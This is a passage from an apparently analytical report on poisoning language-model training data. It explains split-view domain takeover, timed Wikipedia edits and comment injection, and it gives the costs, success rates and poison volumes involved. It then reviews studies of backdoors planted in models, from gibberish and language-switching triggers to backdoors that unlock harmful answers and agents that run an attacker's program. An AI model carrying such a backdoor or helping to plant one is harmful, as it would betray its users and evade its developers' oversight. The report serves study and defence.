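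Even without detailed logs, Microsoft could have compared the models with older copies to see whether anyone had altered them. This works only for files with a trustworthy earlier copy. The comparison would not reveal who made a change or whether anyone had read the private files.

Logs are also of limited use when an intruder has a valid credential, because the activity can look normal. An attacker used Fireworks' credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber's alerts never fired.

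An experiment by the security company Dragos gives more direct evidence that unauthorised reading goes unnoticed. Between July and November 2026, it sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained unique web addresses and credentials that would alert Dragos if anyone used them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties did. An ordinary customer's password would not have triggered an alert. The experiment did not measure how often anyone alters data.

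The Beijing company took more than 17 hours to notice the damage to its data, even though a whole team's files were disappearing. A subtle edit would be much harder to spot. At the average document length in Dolma 3, the 250 poisoned documents from the experiment that Graf and colleagues cite would take up less than two megabytes. Adding them to a corpus would not stop any projects or prompt complaints.

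The shortage of reported cases is reasonable evidence that criminals who want quick money seldom alter training data. It is weak evidence about a patient attacker who wants to influence a model, because a store without good records would probably look the same whether or not that attacker had succeeded. Hugging Face's finding about its public datasets is stronger evidence than a similar statement about a private store would be, because its repositories keep a history of changes and many people have downloaded copies that they can compare with the current version.

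### Limiting who can write

Four common controls would have helped. *Least privilege* gives each person or program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. *Separate write credentials* require one key to read data and a different key to change it. *Versioned storage* saves the earlier version whenever someone overwrites or deletes a file. *Two-person approval* delays a change until a second person agrees to it.

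| Case | Least privilege | Separate write credentials | Versioned storage | Two-person approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's link | Would have protected the private files and blocked changes | Would have blocked changes but not reading | Could have reversed changes | Might have caught the link before publication |
| DeepSeek's database | Would have shut outsiders out | Would have blocked changes but not reading | Could have reversed changes | Might have caught the open setting |
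| Mercor's breach | Might have limited the theft | Little use against theft | No use against theft | Might have delayed the LiteLLM update |
| Cursor's extension | Might have stopped the attacker reaching the delivery servers | Would have helped if kept away from other systems | Could have sped up recovery | Would have blocked the change if it covered those servers |
| Beijing deletion | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it if the old login could only read | Could have restored the files | Would have blocked a mass deletion |
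| ByteDance's code (alleged) | Limited use if the intern's work required access | Limited use for the same reason | Could have restored the code | Might have caught the changes |

Least privilege, which means giving users only the access they need, would have helped most in these cases, often with little effort. Microsoft's researchers could have shared a read-only link to the models alone. Wiz also recommends a separate storage account for files meant for outsiders, so that a carelessly shared link cannot expose private files. The Beijing company had already decided the drama team no longer needed the old cluster, but it relied on a message when it should have disabled the team's logins.

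Cursor had applied the principle to its traces by giving Fireworks a key that could only read them. This protected the traces from being changed, but they contained credentials that gave access to other systems. Cursor has since started scanning its stores for secrets. Foma argues that it is better to remove secrets before a trace is saved, because a later scan leaves them exposed until it finds them.

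Versioned storage protects data only if the people and programs that normally write to it cannot erase old versions. Otherwise, an intruder with a stolen write credential could delete the history along with the files. The store must also keep old versions long enough for someone to discover a change. If Microsoft's account had kept them for 90 days, for example, they could not have been used to undo a change made in the link's first year and discovered in its third. Storing several versions of a large corpus is expensive, so companies have a reason to delete old ones sooner.

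Two-person approval has to cover every route by which data can change. The attacker in the Cursor case put the false extension directly on the servers that deliver it. The main registry never contained it, so an approval step at the registry would have made no difference. Azure could not have required a second person to approve the creation of Microsoft's link, because the researcher created it on their own computer. The research team could have required a second person's approval before anyone added the link to the public repository, and again before anyone extended its expiry date to 2051.

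Approval works best for code, which is usually short enough to read. A colleague who checked changes to ByteDance's training program before it ran would have had a fair chance of spotting sabotage. A reviewer of a new batch of ten million documents can check only the program that produced it, the totals and a small sample. An employee who slipped 250 poisoned documents into the batch would probably get it approved. Signed records of each revision, which the NSA recommends, could later identify who submitted the batch, but only after someone had found the poisoned documents.

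## How altered content gets into training data

People without access to a developer's storage can still influence its training data through the websites the data comes from. They can take over a web address that a dataset already lists, edit a page shortly before somebody copies it, or add text to other people's pages. Propagandists and opponents of AI also publish their own pages and wait for crawlers to collect them. In each case, the content must still get past the developer's filters.

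### Taking over an address that a dataset lists

Datasets such as LAION-400M consist of web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the images separately. Carlini and colleagues use the term *split-view poisoning* for an attack in which the curator saw one image at an address and later users receive another. An attacker can do this by buying a domain, the registered name of a website, after its owner stops paying for it. The attacker then controls what every listed address on that domain returns, and doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset.

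In 2022 the researchers checked which domains in ten image datasets had expired. Expired domains accounted for 0.29 percent of the images in one of LAION's newest datasets and 6.48 percent of those in PubFig, a 2010 set of photographs of well-known people. Older datasets generally had a larger share, but COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images.

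A smaller budget of $60 would also have worked. At 2023 prices, it would have bought a year's control of about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M, which is 0.01 percent of either dataset.

The attacker cannot change the captions, because they are part of the published list. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose purchasable addresses whose captions already contained a useful word, such as "apple". For each of ten words, they replaced 1,000 of these images in their own copy of LAION-400M with a single unrelated picture, using a different picture for each word. A model trained on the altered copy gave the pictures the intended wrong labels in 60 percent of cases.

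People were still downloading these datasets years after their release. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and logged the requests. Using a strict test that excluded partial downloads, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had actually carried out the attack. For Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they had the original images, so they could look for changed ones on domains with new owners. They found one such domain, whose owner had bought it as a speculative investment and returned an advertisement for every image request. LAION-400M was harder to check, because 183 million of its 408 million images had changed by August 2022, and sites often resize or replace images for innocent reasons. A sample of a few thousand domains,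 including the 700 with the most changed images, contained nothing that looked malicious. These results are reassuring about the period before the paper appeared, but they don't cover any attacks made after it publicised the method.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference complained that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes of their images, which stop the attack if the download program checks them.

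Split-view poisoning doesn't work on text taken from Common Crawl, which distributes copies of the pages its crawler downloaded. To alter that text, an attacker has to change a page before the crawler downloads it.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling its live site and offers them regular snapshots of all its articles instead. Anyone can edit an article, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a false edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the next snapshot. *Frontrunning* means timing the edit so that it is still there when the snapshot program copies the article. Volunteers may remove the edit from the live site minutes later, but it stays in that snapshot permanently.

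When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's snapshots in 2022, the English edition began one on the 1st and 20th of each month. Programs copied the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, taking nearly a day. An attacker could therefore use an earlier snapshot to predict roughly when the next one would reach a given article. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour. The time the earlier snapshot had reached the article was also uncertain by up to about half an hour, so an attacker would need to allow roughly an hour in total.

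An edit must be made before the article is copied into the snapshot, but late enough that volunteers are unlikely to undo it first. In 18 months of edit histories, about 32 percent of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. Using the timing that worked best overall, the researchers calculated the chance of success for each article, which averaged 6.5 percent. This is much lower than 32 percent because they made cautious assumptions, counting an edit as too late if there was any chance that it had missed the snapshot and giving volunteers until the latest possible copying time to remove it.

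They repeated the estimate for 35 other language editions, and 22 of them were easier to poison than the English one. The results ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. Training sets in those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

In practice, nobody could alter 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia this way, because the site limits how fast people can edit and bans those who abuse it. But few attackers would need to alter that much. Wikipedia supplies about 6.7 million articles to Dolma 3, or 0.067 percent of its documents. In one experiment, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor. To get that many into Dolma 3 through Wikipedia, an attacker would have to succeed with about one article in 27,000, and could try again at each snapshot.

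Carlini and colleagues made no Wikipedia edits, for ethical reasons, so they based their estimate on how quickly volunteers undo ordinary bad edits. A carefully worded falsehood might last longer than typical vandalism, but a burst of similar edits might attract attention sooner. The researchers also altered no public dataset. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists Wikipedia and LAION among real-world cases of data poisoning, which overstates what happened if it refers to this research.

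### Posting comments on other people's pages

Split-view poisoning and frontrunning both require an attacker to know which addresses or articles a dataset will contain. In *third-party injection*, the attacker adds text to pages that other people own without knowing which of them a developer will use. Graf and colleagues studied the case of comments posted by automated programs, and devised a way to estimate their inclusion probability. They call it HalfLife, and it multiplies three probabilities:

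P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the earlier stages. To measure the first, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release and detected comments on 3.4 percent of them. To measure the other two, they added invented comments to saved copies of real pages. Of these comments, 71.9 percent survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed Dolma 3's filters. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.00134, or about 0.13 percent.

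At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus has to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Most of the losses come at the start, because so few pages have comments:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page accepts comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,338 |
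| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

So the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, and the other 183,500 attempts would end at pages with nowhere to post one. If 3.4 percent of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 release have comments, that release alone contains about 73 million suitable pages.

The 3.4 percent is probably too high, because it includes every page with detected comments, and many sites accept comments only from people with an account. A breakdown by comment software shows that about 23 percent of pages with comments let visitors post without one. An attacker who used only those pages would have to try roughly 820,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, assuming they pass the later stages at the same rate. That is still within the range of 100,000 to one million pages that Graf and colleagues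 give for an attacker with a lower inclusion probability than they measured. An attacker willing to create accounts could reach 250 with fewer.

Graf and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 write comments containing false claims, run them through the filters, and revise them based on the results. After several rounds, the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. Because the filters score whole pages, an attacker would gain more by choosing pages likely to pass than by rewording the comments.

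The estimate also assumes that the developer trains on the page's original wording, but some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose first. Graf and colleagues tested how this affected several kinds of poison that had already passed the filters. Claims that one car maker was better than its rival survived in 65.3 percent of documents, because a faithful paraphrase repeats the claim. The nonsense strings and repeated instructions used in other attacks almost always disappeared. A trigger meant to unlock harmful answers survived in only 6.7 percent of documents. If a developer rewrote everything it collected, an attacker planting such a trigger would need nearly three million attempts instead of 190,000.

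No one has tested the whole route on the live web. Graf and colleagues posted comments only to their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment software, and confirmed that the comments appeared in the page code and the extracted text. Real sites may use spam filters or moderators to block automated comments, and these defenses are not visible in a saved page. The researchers also used Common Crawl as a stand-in for large AI companies' crawlers, which may visit different pages.

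The filtering figures come only from the Dolma 3 pipeline, and a different pipeline could change the result completely. For example, if a developer's extraction program removed all comments, the second probability would be zero no matter how many attempts the attacker made. The 190,000 attempts are therefore not independent, since one decision by the developer can make nearly all of them fail together. But a company that trains on a corpus someone else has prepared inherits that person's decision about comments. Graf and colleagues expect developers of models in less common languages to be especially exposed, because fewer comments can make up a noticeable share of a small body of text.

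### Why advertisements do not get in

Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to adverts and found that their text never reaches the corpus. Adverts might otherwise have been an easier way for an attacker to add text through other people's pages, since advertising networks place paid adverts on thousands of sites whose owners don't approve each one.

Most sites leave an empty space for an advert and fill it only when a reader's browser runs the page's scripts. The browser then contacts an advertising network, which auctions the space and sends back the winner's advert. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it saves the empty space. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found that 92.9 percent were empty placeholders. Nearly all the rest were fragments they could not classify, a few were image banners, and none contained a text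 advert.

Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers also revisited 10,000 pages with one that does. Most of the slots now filled, but 75.9 percent of them displayed the advert in a frame, which works like a separate web page embedded in the first. Browsers keep a frame's contents separate from the surrounding page for security, and the crawler did not collect them as part of the page's text. Another 5.6 percent of slots added text to the page, but it was topic suggestions generated by Google and stray code, none of it written by the advertiser.

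The second probability in the formula is therefore zero for these adverts, however many the attacker buys. The finding doesn't cover sponsored articles, which the site's owner publishes like any other page. A crawler could collect these articles normally, but the attacker would have to persuade each owner to accept one.

### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

Someone who owns a website can put anything on it. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish Russian propaganda in many languages and have used AI tools to produce millions of items. *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, concludes that the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. The audit found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

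DFRLab attributes part of this growth to the site's sitemap, a list of its pages that lets crawlers find them without following links. Many ordinary sites also publish sitemaps. The number of pages on Pravda's site has grown much faster than the number in Common Crawl's archive, so Common Crawl has collected only part of what Pravda publishes.

Forty thousand Pravda pages are a tiny share of an archive that adds about two billion pages with each release. Ai2 kept roughly one in 80 of the web documents it started with, and at that rate about 500 of them would reach a finished corpus. The real number could be well above or below that, since the filters may remove Pravda's pages more or less often than the average page. Dolma 3 can contain very little of this material because it uses releases only up to the end of 2024.

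DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had reached Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. A base model has been through pre-training but not the later training that turns it into a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. DFRLab gave it the opening of a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model produced the rest of it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

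The same test failed with Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of the operation's sites, Reliable Russian News, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. A model may not have learned from an archived page, because Meta removes duplicates and filters the data before training.

A long passage reproduced almost exactly is strong evidence that the model was trained on that passage, though Meta may have obtained it from another website instead of Common Crawl. Failure to reproduce a text is weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because models memorise mainly text that is repeated in their training data. Llama could have been trained on some of Doppelgänger's pages once and learned their claims without their wording.

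Pravda's effect on models is unknown. DFRLab could not use the Llama model to look for Pravda articles because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda had published most of its content. DFRLab predicts that the archived pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This prediction is plausible for obscure topics with few other sources, such as the alleged laboratories, but the audit did not test it.

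Technical problems can also keep propaganda out of training data. Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that republish Chinese state media on sites presented as independent news. Many of its sites use scripts to load their articles, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the article text. But the sites also carried paid press releases that didn't depend on scripts, and the Llama model reproduced one almost exactly. It was a Chinese state broadcaster's announcement of a documentary about the Iraq War.

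### State media and its copies

Researchers know Pravda's domains, so its pages are easy to find and developers can block them by domain name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of the training data. The paper cites domains linked to Russian state media that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. The developers also filter Russian-language text by topic because, they say, Russian law suppresses competing views on subjects such as gay rights.

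Evidence from Chinese-language data suggests that blocking domains would miss most text copied from state-controlled articles. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million documents in that part, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so blocking all of those domains would leave the other 88 percent in the dataset.

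The share that matched was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3.28 and 23.98 percent depending on the subject. Waight and colleagues also gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases distinctive of this material. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as large a share as for common phrases from the Chinese web, and newer models completed more. These results suggest that state-scripted text has passed the filters of large companies as well as those of public datasets.

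Waight and colleagues compare this process to data poisoning but note that it can happen without anyone intending it. Governments wrote most of this text for human readers, and other people copied it. Pravda's case is different if DFRLab is right about its purpose, but a filter processes only the text, so it can't distinguish between the two motives.

The balance of a corpus can also shift when publishers withdraw their content. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, traced state-owned and state-funded media in FineWeb, another public dataset built from Common Crawl. They separated outlets under government editorial control from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of the English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent by mid-2025. Much of the change came after late 2024, when the number of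 pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to publishers opting out of web crawling.

The figures use a 2025 classification for every year, although some outlets have changed status since 2013. The rise is similar with the 2022 classification, from 33 to 82 percent. All state media together made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, down from 0.36 percent in 2013, so controlled outlets are a growing share of a small category. The category is large in some other languages. State media supply 17.8 percent of all Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of the dataset, and controlled outlets account for well over half of those. Publishers who block crawlers to protect their work may therefore leave future models with a more one-sided account of the news, even though no one has added or changed any pages.

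### Sabotage by opponents of AI

Some people want to damage AI models in general, rather than change what they say about a particular subject. The Poison Fountain project launched in January 2026 with the stated aim "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and think regulation cannot stop it. They ask website owners to place hidden links on their pages, which lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs. A model trained on enough of this code might write worse programs.

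An anonymous member of Poison Fountain told The Register that people at major American AI companies were involved. The security news site Red Hot Cyber reports that there are five participants, some of whom work for such companies, and that the idea came largely from the October 2025 experiment with 250 poisoned documents. That experiment is a poor guide to Poison Fountain's chances of success, because it tested a backdoor tied to a specific trigger, while Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse at everything.

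Because website owners cooperate, nobody has to find a form or get past a moderator, as an attacker posting comments would. A crawler still has to follow the hidden links, and the pages still have to pass the developer's filters. Rule-based filters like Ai2's reject text with too many symbols, which might remove many pages that consist mostly of code. AI companies can also follow the links themselves and use what they find to build a filter. But code with a subtle logic error looks much like correct code, so any that gets past the general filters could be hard to recognise.

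No published measurement shows how many sites have joined, how much of the code has entered a training corpus, or whether any model has become worse. At the launch, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how widely the project would be adopted and whether the companies could filter out its data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a growing movement and warns of collateral damage.

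The best-known success of this movement involved a search summary rather than training. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since January, and that misinformation groups had got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to display a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a false post that the system has just looked up, so the incident is not evidence that the post had reached any training data. If sabotaging training data does work, it will probably affect small developers first, since they rely more on public crawls and have fewer people to check them.

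## How much altered training data changes a model

An attacker who gets text into a corpus still has to change the behavior of a model trained on it. Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that this required poisoning a fixed share of the training data. In 2024 experiments, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker control of 0.1 percent of the pre-training text. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned documents for a larger model, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

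### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Half of the models, covering all four sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model out of a given amount of computing. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times.

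The backdoor in this experiment made a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They then compared the continuations' *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is and is very high for gibberish. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had clearly degraded.

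The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training in models of every size when it used 250 poisoned documents, but failed in all of them when it used 100. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. The table compares this result with the older assumption and includes Ai2's Dolma 3 mix to show what each implies for a much bigger corpus.

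| Training text | Documents needed if the attacker needs 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 5.93 trillion tokens (Dolma 3 mix, not tested) | about 3.5 million | 0.000007% |

Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text they read. This can't be the whole explanation, because the amount of clean text made little difference even between models of the same size. The 600-million-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether they were reading half the usual amount of text, the usual amount or twice that.

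Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the backdoor was simple and low-stakes. The researchers chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because they could measure it right after pre-training. A model at that stage will often continue a harmful text even without a backdoor, so researchers can't test whether a backdoor unlocks harmful answers until later training has taught the model to refuse them.

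### Other behaviours and other stages of training

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Training from scratch is expensive, so they used Pythia, an open family of models with published copies saved at many points in training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point, with poisoned passages making up between 0.1 and 5 percent of the text. Success again depended on how many poisoned passages the model was trained on, and their share of the text hardly mattered.

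One test required far more than 250 poisoned passages. The researchers took copies of Pythia from three points in its training and trained them further on only poisoned text. A model processes examples in groups called batches and updates its weights after each one. All three copies learned to switch languages after four batches of 1,024 passages, or about 4,100 in total. Concentrating the poisoned passages probably raised the number needed, since the researchers found that a model needed more of them when each batch contained a lot. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior.

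Attacks during fine-tuning needed fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the backdoor worked more than 80 percent of the time once between 50 and 90 of the examples were poisoned.

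In a curve fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is almost no growth. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation. Training settings mattered much more than dataset size. Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, by a factor of 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. So 250 is the result for one attack under one set of conditions, and a developer can't treat it as a safety limit.

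### Whether more clean data helps

*AI Data Security*, the joint government guidance published in May 2025, advises developers to outnumber poisoned data with clean data. This would work if an attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the corpus, but results that Souly and colleagues published five months later weaken the case for it against backdoors. Their largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as their smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents compromised both.

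Collecting more data from the same sources can make poisoning worse. If a billion web pages contain 125 poisoned documents, a developer who adds another billion similar pages will probably collect about 125 more. The poisoned share stays about the same, but the number of poisoned documents doubles to about 250.

The advice is better suited to attacks meant to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data contained poison, and measured how much worse the poisoned one predicted clean text. The results roughly followed a power law:

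Δ ≈ C × ε^k

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and k depend on the model and how long it has trained. The value of k determines how fast the damage falls as clean data dilutes the poison. Halder and colleagues prove that in a smooth, well-behaved training problem k would generally be 2, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. In their experiments, k was not a whole number.

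A possible explanation comes from a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A parameter q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they become more extreme, and the damage scales with the poisoned share raised to the power k. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the size of the problem, k is q/(q + 2), and if data is far more plentiful than that, k is 2 − 2/q. For q = 4, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth reduces the damage about 5 times in the first case and 32 times in the second. That real language models behave this way is still a hypothesis, but the measurements alone suggest that a sabotage project such as Poison Fountain would have to supply far more text than someone planting a backdoor.

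Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German in 72 percent of tests that mentioned Michael and in none of the others.

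Models can pick up traits from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait, provided both started from the same weights. The surprising part is that this needed clean data. Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that in the poisoned lists, Michael's name and the number task always appear together. Training can't separate them, and mostly ties German to the task, so nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the only thing German can go with. They express this as a formula:

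L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

In this formula, L is the fraction of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in conversation, p is the number of poisoned examples, and n is the number of clean ones. The value q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76 percent, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3 percent.

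Unrelated data produced little or none of the effect. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In a different experiment, on examples of a model cheating at tasks, general instructions raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.7 to 9.7 percent, while closely matching data raised it to 15.7 percent. In all these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned small models on poison they had made themselves, and nobody has looked for the effect in pre-training. Clarke and colleagues also cite studies in which clean data weakened an attack. In one, a model almost stopped passing on its trait when a quarter of the examples came from an unaffected model.

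A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone might find nothing wrong, but the same data might still create a backdoor when it is mixed into a larger dataset.

### Clean training after the poison

Clean data affects a backdoor differently when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in with it. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though all the backdoors had worked almost perfectly at the start. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

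Training directly against the planted behaviour reduced it much faster. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 percent, and 2,000 almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. This is encouraging for behaviours that developers already train against, such as answering harmful requests. It is less encouraging for unusual behaviours, because a developer who doesn't know that a model will switch to German has no reason to write examples to correct it.

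### Planted opinions

The motoring comment described earlier has no trigger, because its writer wants a model to prefer one make of car in every conversation. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of attack by training models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on filtered web text with invented comments mixed in. The comments favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers then gave each model pairs of statements that were identical except for the swapped company names, and recorded how often it rated the statement expressing the planted preference as more likely.

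A clean 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the planted preference 52.5 percent of the time, close to chance. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, first after pre-training and then after instruction tuning on data that contained no poison. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning that turns the model into an assistant.

| Poisoned share of tokens | Shift after pre-training | Shift after instruction tuning |
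|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Even the lowest dose of poisoned data had a clear effect after pre-training, but instruction tuning removed most of that effect at every dose. Using a hundred times more poisoned data barely changed the effect that remained. The test used only 20 held-out statements for each pair of companies, so a shift of two or three points could be partly noise.

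Smaller models kept more of the preference. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of its shift through instruction tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The format of the comments also mattered. These results come from comments laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, so that the text looked more like an ordinary comment, the largest model's shift after tuning was effectively zero (−0.3 points).

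### Why 250 documents are not 250 comments

By the earlier calculation, an attacker could get 250 comments into a corpus by trying about 190,000 pages, but no one has shown that so little text can plant a backdoor. The number 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, where the average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain around 12,500 tokens of poison, about a thirty-fourth of the amount in the gibberish experiment.

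An attacker also can't expect 250 comments to produce the 11.2-point shift. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so their largest model was trained on roughly 52 billion tokens. The lowest dose, 0.001 percent, is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. Neither paper gives the comment count, which is a rough conversion that assumes every comment is of average length. At the measured inclusion probability of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to get 10,000 comments into a corpus.

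Even that may be too few in practice. For each pair of companies, the researchers used only 40 different texts as poison, so each one must have appeared about 260 times in the largest model's training data. They added these texts after filtering, so the step that removes repeated passages could not catch them. An attacker on the web would have to vary the wording, which might work just as well or better, but the researchers did not test this.

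It is also unclear whether an attacker planting an opinion needs a certain number of comments or a certain share of the text. Graf and colleagues set the amount as a share, but their models were trained on different amounts of text, so the same conversion allows a rough comparison. The results are mixed. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points after about 5,200 comments, and the 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 points after about 5,700, although they made up only a tenth as large a share of its text. This suggests that the number matters rather than the share. However, the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points after about 12,000 comments, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by only 11.2 points after a similar number.

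In a large corpus, an attacker would need far more altered comments if the effect depends on their share of the data than if it depends only on their number. In the Dolma 3 mix, 0.001 percent of the tokens would be about 1.2 million comments, but if only the number matters, 10,000 might be enough there too.

### Harmful actions by agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pre-training data could make an agent attack its own user, a far more serious harm than gibberish or brand preferences. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on web text containing poison, then used three further stages of training on clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent download and run a program from the attacker.

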